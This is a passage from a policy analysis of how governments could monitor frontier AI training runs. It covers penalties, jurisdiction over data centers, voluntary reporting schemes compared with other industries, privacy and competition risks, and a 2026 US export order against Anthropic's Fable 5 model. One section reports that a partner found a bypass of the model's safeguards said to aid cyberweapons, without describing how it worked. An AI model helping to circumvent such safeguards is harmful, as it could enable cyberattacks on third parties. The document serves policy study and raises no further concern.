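| SB 1047, for cluster operators (vetoed) | $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, $10 million for related violations together | $5,000 for a first violation |
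| US export controls (civil) | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | $6 million on $30 million of chips |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1,000, plus the risk of prison |

A firm with $68 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the state fines are too small to deter it by themselves, though a public lawsuit by an attorney general could do more damage than the fine. Serious export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, which a company can't serve on an executive's behalf. The bureau can also bar a company from receiving US technology. That could be worse than any fine in the table for a cloud provider that needs new chips every year.

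Under a voluntary scheme, a provider can penalize a customer mainly by reducing its capacity, suspending its account or refusing to renew its contract, and each of these can lose the provider revenue. The provider could not rely on copying the EU's fine into its terms of service, because US courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the likely loss.

Knowingly making a materially false statement to the US government, even in a voluntary report, is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A provider can therefore leave a voluntary scheme without breaking the law, but it may commit a felony if it stays and sends false figures.

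### Jurisdiction over data centers, developers and markets

A government has a way to enforce rules on a training run if the chips are in its territory, the developer is based there, or the developer sells the model there. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write that governments with neither large AI developers nor a large market might still gain influence by hosting data centers. To find out which countries could do this, they examined all the regions where six large US and Chinese cloud companies offered services in October 2023, and interviewed ten experts.

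The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip counted, and eight of those were in the United States and one in the Netherlands. A US duty on cloud providers would have covered nearly all of the H100 regions, while an EU duty would have covered one. This is a good reason for the EU to rely on developers, since a company in California must follow the AI Act to sell its model in Europe.

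The census counted regions rather than chips, and it left out private data centers and Google's own chips. It is also three years old. At the time, Malaysia had only one region with AI chips, and those chips were a 2017 model. Since the census, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have regularly appeared on lists of the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips, according to The National Law Review.

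US export controls on AI chips still apply when the chips are in foreign data centers, including those of non-US companies. They don't apply to chips that China designs and makes itself, and neither US nor EU cloud rules cover a Chinese developer that trains on those chips in China. The EU's AI Act would apply if the developer placed the model on the European market. Cooperation by cloud providers doesn't cover data centers that developers own, and a legal mandate does only if it also applies to data center owners. Spreading training over several sites or providers can weaken monitoring under any of these arrangements.

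The US government can also put pressure on other governments. In the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Private companies can impose requirements abroad too. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. The software could help show that a chip is where its owner claims, but a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

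### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Enforcing a US rule abroad depends heavily on the host country, and Malaysia is an example. On November 12, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Commerce Department filed its remote-access rule four days later. At the time of the minister's statement, Malaysia was facing renewed questions about whether companies used the country to get around US restrictions.

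The bill would require operators to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import, but only chips that US export controls cover. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the digital ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China and was waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. The ministry expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Existing data centers must obtain US licenses by mid-February, so the law will probably come too late to help with the first applications.

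Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that the ministry's lack of customer data was understandable. Malaysia had not previously required operators to disclose it, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the computing power. Tan wants a secure, confidential way to report customer data.

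Malaysia's plan to use electricity figures could help officials notice an undeclared cluster capable of frontier training, but it is poorly suited to policing the much lower limit in the US rule. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that variations in chips' actual power use and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. A cluster of 758 H100s, enough to exceed the US threshold, draws roughly one megawatt. That is 2% of the power of a 50-megawatt data center, and ordinary variation could easily hide it. The 38,000 H100s in a frontier run would draw about 53 megawatts, more than the whole facility uses.

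### Voluntary programs in other industries

Few cloud providers have run a monitoring scheme that researchers could study, so the best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises comes from other industries. The US chemical industry launched its Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years, the program had no outside inspections and no explicit sanctions.

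In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program's effect on pollution. They compared the toxic emissions that about 3,600 facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 with the emissions expected for each facility's size and industry. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it requires.

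Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Companies also reported their own emissions. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later addressed the first problem with statistical methods that account for the choice to join. In a 2013 study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds.

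The difference may arise because an explosion harms the company and can't be hidden, while the public can't easily see somewhat higher emissions. If so, voluntary schemes should work better for securing model weights, where a failure hurts the developer, than for reporting customers' training runs, where an omission may go unnoticed and even be profitable. The comparison is imperfect because the chemical program had well over 100 member companies, whereas only a few cloud providers can host a frontier run. In a group that small, members might notice more easily when one stops cooperating.

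A voluntary scheme for monitoring training runs would depend on a few participants as heavily as the US government's system for sharing information about cyberattacks did. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits if they voluntarily shared technical signs of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of signs shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because a single federal agency had stopped contributing.

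Reporting of the attacks themselves was also patchy. In 2022, the FBI secretly entered the computer network of Hive, a gang that locked victims' data and demanded ransoms, and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. This evidence is unusually good because investigators rarely have an independent list of victims to compare with the reports they receive.

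In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the East Coast. Within weeks, the government ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Congress decided that voluntary reporting was not enough, and in March 2022 it passed a law extending the duty to critical infrastructure in general, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. The law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which proposed a rule in 2024 but postponed the final version to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

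This history suggests that mandates help with detection but are slow. It can't show how much a legal duty raises reporting, because nobody has a list like the Hive one for companies under the new rule. AI developers also have different motives from crime victims, who may stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. A developer that hides a training run does so to gain an advantage. The proposed cyber rule would cover hundreds of thousands of organizations, so it would be much harder to administer than a duty on a few dozen companies.

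### Measuring the chance of detection

The dispute over authority will end when Congress passes a remote-access provision or a court rules on the bureau's interpretation. Legislators can choose the amount of a fine. Nobody knows how likely a violation is to be detected, although every calculation about deterrence depends on that probability.

Governments could use drills to measure how often officials catch missing or understated training runs. A regulator would arrange for cooperating developers to omit or understate some real training runs in their reports, without telling the officials who check the reports. The Department of Homeland Security tests airport checkpoints in a similar way, and news organizations reported in 2015 that its undercover teams had carried banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The law would have to permit the false reports, and a small independent office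 would have to keep the true figures.

If officials found 12 of 30 staged violations, the estimated chance of detection would be 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. The maximum EU fine would deter the firm that stood to gain $570 million if the chance were 40%, but not if it were 25%. If officials found 40 of 100 staged violations, the range would narrow to roughly 31% to 50%, and the fine would deter the firm even at the low end. There are too few frontier runs to stage 100 violations, so most of the drills would have to use smaller runs, which are harder to spot.

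The regulator should run the drills separately with only developers' reports, with providers' voluntary records added, and with records that providers must supply by law. If voluntary records improved detection as much as compulsory ones, the main reason for a mandate would be to keep cloud providers in the scheme. If compulsory records improved detection much more than voluntary ones, which added little, governments would have a strong reason to legislate.

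## The risks each arrangement introduces

Monitoring can do harm even when it works as planned. Some critics expect the harm to outweigh any benefit, and would rather governments adopted none of the three arrangements.

### The case against any monitoring

Training a model is lawful, and nearly all large runs lead to ordinary commercial products. Harm usually comes later, when someone uses a model to attack a network or design a weapon. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, raised this point about the Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud providers. It cited criminals' use of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and suggested that officials might do better to look for dangerous models in use. If they kept focusing on training, it wanted them to explain how training leads to cyberattacks. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens,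 so its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the US threshold.

Critics also argue that a channel for monitoring customers will attract people it wasn't meant for. A 1994 law requires US phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. In 2024, Chinese state hackers broke into several of these companies and, according to the FBI, copied information that police had requested under court orders. The same hackers would be interested in records of training runs.

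Governments can also start using a reporting channel for new purposes. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 mainly to combat tax evasion and organized crime, and extended it to terrorism after the attacks of 2001. The Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000, then worth more than $80,000 in today's money, and the figure has not changed. Inflation has therefore brought in transactions that are ever smaller in real terms, without a vote. Falling chip prices could similarly bring less expensive training runs over a fixed compute threshold.

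Reporting rules would burden small research groups the most. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for biological models low enough that a laboratory with a few dozen chips could reach it, and such laboratories rarely employ compliance staff. They might drop an experiment to avoid the paperwork. Critics say the public would gain little in return, because dangerous models can fall below the threshold and investigators can already subpoena records about a particular suspect.

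This case is convincing against identity checks on millions of cloud customers, which is what most of the critics' evidence concerns. It is weaker against a short notice for the few dozen largest runs, because the companies involved have lawyers and the notice need not describe their research. A narrow duty could still grow, and careful drafting reduces that risk only until lawmakers amend the law.

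### Customers' records and developers' plans

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized companies, objected to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned that customers would have to send in scans of identity documents, which hackers might try to steal.

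A scheme limited to frontier runs would hold personal data on only a few hundred directors and owners, but its commercial secrets would be far more valuable. A single file could show when every leading developer planned to train its next model, where, and on how many chips. This risk is greatest under a mandate on developers, because developers can report the most. Cooperation leaves more of the records spread among providers, but customers must then rely on each provider's security and contract terms.

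Governments have failed to keep comparable records secret. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people. In 2020, news organizations published findings from more than 2,100 confidential bank reports that a Treasury official had leaked. The leak is more worrying for a register of training runs, because one employee could memorize the important facts about 40 runs.

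The best way to protect developers' information is to collect less of it. Officials need the dates, chip-hours and a contact person to know that a run is under way. They could visit the developer's office to inspect forecasts of the model's abilities and details of its security, and leave the documents there.

### What US courts have allowed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks, customers and a civil liberties group argued that the Bank Secrecy Act violated it. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The majority held that making banks keep copies of checks was not a search, because the government still needed a subpoena or similar process to see them. The Court also upheld the duty to report large cash transactions, because the banks were parties to them and the regulations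 required limited, relevant information. Two of the six justices in the majority added that significantly extending the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that made hotels record their guests' names, vehicles and payment details and show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral official review a demand before they faced punishment. The hotel owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and the Court did not rule on it.

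Together, these cases suggest that Congress could require cloud providers to keep compute records and report a few facts about very large runs. Providers would need a way to challenge surprise demands for more information before a judge or other neutral reviewer. A duty to report on every customer would be legally riskier. In 2019, a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law requiring Airbnb and similar companies to hand over monthly data on all their hosts, finding that it probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights.

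These rights mostly protect the company that holds the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer has no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records. The Court made an exception for cell phone location data in 2018, but records of a developer's chip-hours look more like bank records. The Constitution gives a customer even less protection under cooperation, because a provider that volunteers information isn't conducting a government search. The customer then depends on its contract and the Stored Communications Act.

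Developers could challenge a reporting mandate on free speech grounds. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and similar material. A requirement to report how many computing operations a training run uses is less vulnerable to such a challenge than a requirement to give opinions about catastrophic risk.

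### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including directors' home addresses, identity documents and many login records, but normally not a company's chip-hours. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major cloud companies, pointed out that the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A US legal duty to collect such data wouldn't by itself justify processing it, because the GDPR accepts only legal obligations under EU or member states' law. The provider would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's.

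In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations warned that the checks could also endanger the EU's decision to let personal data flow to certified US companies. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European law. Sharing even a customer's chip-hours with a foreign government could therefore cause a dispute.

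European governments also face legal limits. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep connection records on practically everyone. A European duty on cloud providers would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only the largest customers.

A mandate on providers creates the most serious conflict with privacy law, because the provider must collect and pass on data about other people. Cooperation doesn't avoid this conflict, since a company can't consent on behalf of each of its directors by signing a contract. The AI Act largely avoids it, because the developer reports facts about its own model to a European authority. The United States could reduce the conflict by limiting its reports to company-level facts, or by agreeing with the EU on what providers may send.

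### Effects on competition

A cloud provider that also trains models could use monitoring to learn about its rivals. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic. It can already infer much from the size of Anthropic's reservations, but a declaration would also reveal the planned dates and total compute of the next run, and chip counters could show how efficiently Anthropic trains. Under cooperation, only the contract restricts what the provider does with this information. A mandate could ban every use except monitoring and set penalties for violations. A mandate on developers largely avoids the problem if each developer sends its plans to the government, which then asks the provider to confirm only the number of chips and hours.

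Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the proposed identity checks. The Commerce Department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 per customer review. The bank figures are a fair guide to the cost of checking a large company with complicated ownership, but probably not to the cost of checking someone who rents one server.

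These sums hardly matter for frontier runs, where a $4,500 review is about 0.003% of the $164 million rental bill calculated earlier. They matter much more at the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule. At the same $2 per chip-hour, renting out 758 H100s constantly brings in about $13 million a year, so a $1 million setup cost would take about 7.5% of the first year's revenue.

In 2023, the newsletter Interconnected supported customer checks by cloud providers but conceded that they would strengthen the biggest providers, and called it unsurprising that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. It also said the checks would spare AI startups a burden that few could carry themselves. A mandate on developers would return that burden to startups, although a revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 can exempt the smallest developers from most duties.

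The trade groups also predicted that customers would move to foreign clouds to avoid handing over ownership details. They gave reasons but didn't estimate how many customers would leave, and their members had a financial interest in the outcome. A developer that needs tens of thousands of networked chips has few other providers to choose from. Smaller customers can switch more easily, which is another reason to exempt them. The eleven associations also proposed limiting the AI reports to customers from countries of concern. That would reassure allies, but a Chinese developer with a shell company in Singapore could then more easily escape notice.

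### Over-reporting

US banks show what can happen when companies face heavy penalties for failing to report but none for reporting too much. They filed about 81,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1997 and more than 500,000 in 2005. Part of the rise followed large penalties in 2004 against Riggs Bank and AmSouth Bank for failing to report. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives the reports, warned in 2005 of "defensive filing" by banks trying to protect themselves. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million reports.

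The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. According to FinCEN, about 16% of the FBI's active investigations in recent years were directly linked to some kind of bank report. The system clearly helps investigators, but it also creates a very large store of reports about people whom nobody investigates.

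The economist Előd Takáts explained the incentive in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If fines for missed reports are too high, banks report so much that officials can no longer pick out the serious cases. For a cloud provider, reporting a customer pays when:

chance that the run is reportable × chance of being caught if silent × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose a report costs a cloud provider $10,000 in staff time and goodwill, and the provider has a 50% chance of being caught if it wrongly stays silent. With a fine of $1 million, it should report any customer with more than a 2% chance of having a reportable run. With a fine of $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and the provider should report almost every customer.

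A vague reporting duty can lead providers to report too much. Under the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a provider would have violated the rule by failing to report a training transaction it "knows or should know" about, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that almost any AI model could aid some part of a cyberattack, so providers would have to report every foreign customer that used AI. The department planned to publish technical criteria later that would have helped, but it did not intend to seek comments on them first.

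A clear compute threshold leaves much less room for unnecessary reports. In the earlier example, billing records narrowed the reservations to 200 that could have reached the threshold, and 40 of them did. If a frightened provider reported all 200, the government would get 160 unnecessary reports a year, which a small office could read. The coalition also wanted providers to be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their models. That would cut unnecessary reports, but it would remove the independent check unless the provider also compared the certificate with its bills.

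Cooperation with cloud providers tends to leave some large training runs unreported, because a provider faces no fine for failing to report a run and may lose a customer if it does report one. A law that requires developers to report their own runs should produce few false reports, since developers know whether their runs qualify, but they may submit longer documents than necessary.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

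On June 12, 2026, ten days after Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework, the government used export law to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
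| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. An article on Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

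#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology.

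The law is unclear on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released." A Fable user gets answers but never sees the weights. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework plausible on its face, particularly for the weights and for answers that help build cyberweapons, but much less clear for remote use in general.

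#### The two accounts

Rozenshtein relates the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

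Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed minor, already known software flaws. It later tested older and less capable models and reported that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

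Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. But the tests are specific enough for others to repeat, while the government published no technical analysis with its order. The two accounts also do not settle whether Anthropic turned down a reasonable request before the letter arrived.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the partner was Amazon. Amazon also rents chips to Anthropic. It found the bypass by testing the model, not by monitoring those chips, but a developer may still hesitate to let its cloud provider tell the government more.

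### Rights under an agreement and under a statute

Anthropic had shown the government the model before release, but this did not prevent the restrictions. To end them, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No statute sets out these terms, so other developers can't tell whether they would have to accept them.

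The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default, Gold reports. Because this was a request, OpenAI had no order to appeal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

Informal cooperation gives affected companies fewer rights than a well-drafted statute. US courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, and a phone call or suggestion rarely counts as one. A company could argue that officials coerced it, but it would have to prove this while depending on the same officials for its next release. A developer is in an even worse position if its cloud provider suspends it after a private request from the government, because its only clear claim is for breach of contract, and the contract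 probably allows suspension.

However, a statute doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The letter to Anthropic relied on one, and export law limits judicial review. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion, a software company that lost access to Fable, sued on June 23 but dropped its claims after the government lifted the order. No court decided whether the order was lawful. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers had a similar but smaller defect. CCIA complained that the department could revoke a provider's exemption at any time, without notice or appeal.

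The EU's AI Act gives developers better procedural protections. The European Commission must disclose its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine, and the EU's highest court can cancel or change the fine. For the US framework, De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Officials would give written reasons for each decision, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Congress could apply the same rules to any order that stops a training run, with a short exception for emergencies.

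### False assurance

A government that monitors only part of a country's computing may believe that it sees all of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency made a similar mistake in Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at a site the inspectors visited. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

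Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that someone is conducting a large undeclared training run. Suppose also that such a run has a 40% chance of using rented chips, and that cloud providers would detect 90% of runs on those chips. If the providers report nothing, the probability of a hidden run falls only from 20% to about 14%. Officials who forgot about privately owned data centers would estimate it at about 2% and might cancel inspections they still needed.

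Cooperation with cloud providers is the arrangement most likely to make a lack of reports look like proof that there are no hidden training runs, because it misses privately owned data centers and providers that decline to join. Under a mandate on developers, a lack of reports is still weak evidence that there are no hidden runs, since a developer that hides a run won't report it.

Officials could reduce the risk by publishing the share of chips each scheme covers alongside its results. If sales records showed a million AI chips in the country and providers monitored 400,000 of them, officials would have to state that a finding of "no undeclared runs" applied to 40% of the chips.

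### Evidence on the size of the risks

Researchers could use the remote-access rule of November 2026 to test the predictions about competition. They could compare data centers whose computing for Chinese customers was just below the limit with those just above it, before and after February 2027, when existing arrangements begin to need a license. They could record compliance costs, how many customers left and where they went. If most customers stayed and compliance cost less than 1% of revenue, the trade groups' warnings would be weak evidence against a rule for much larger customers. If small cloud providers closed or stopped taking foreign customers altogether, lawmakers should set the threshold for any new duty well above that limit.

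The most useful evidence on privacy would be a log of who opens each compute record and why, which an independent inspector could audit. Frequent requests from tax, immigration or police agencies would support the critics' prediction that monitoring will spread to other purposes. The office receiving the reports could also count how many it follows up with a question or an inspection. If it followed up only a few percent, as in the banks' survey, it would be collecting too much.

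Evidence about official discretion is the hardest to get because informal requests leave few records. Congress could require agencies to record every request to delay or restrict a model or a training run, including those that companies accept without objection, and to publish the number, length and legal basis each year. A few short delays with written reasons would suggest that the June order was an exception. If most restrictions were private requests with no legal basis, the loss of rights would be a greater harm from cooperation than anything the trade groups described in 2024.
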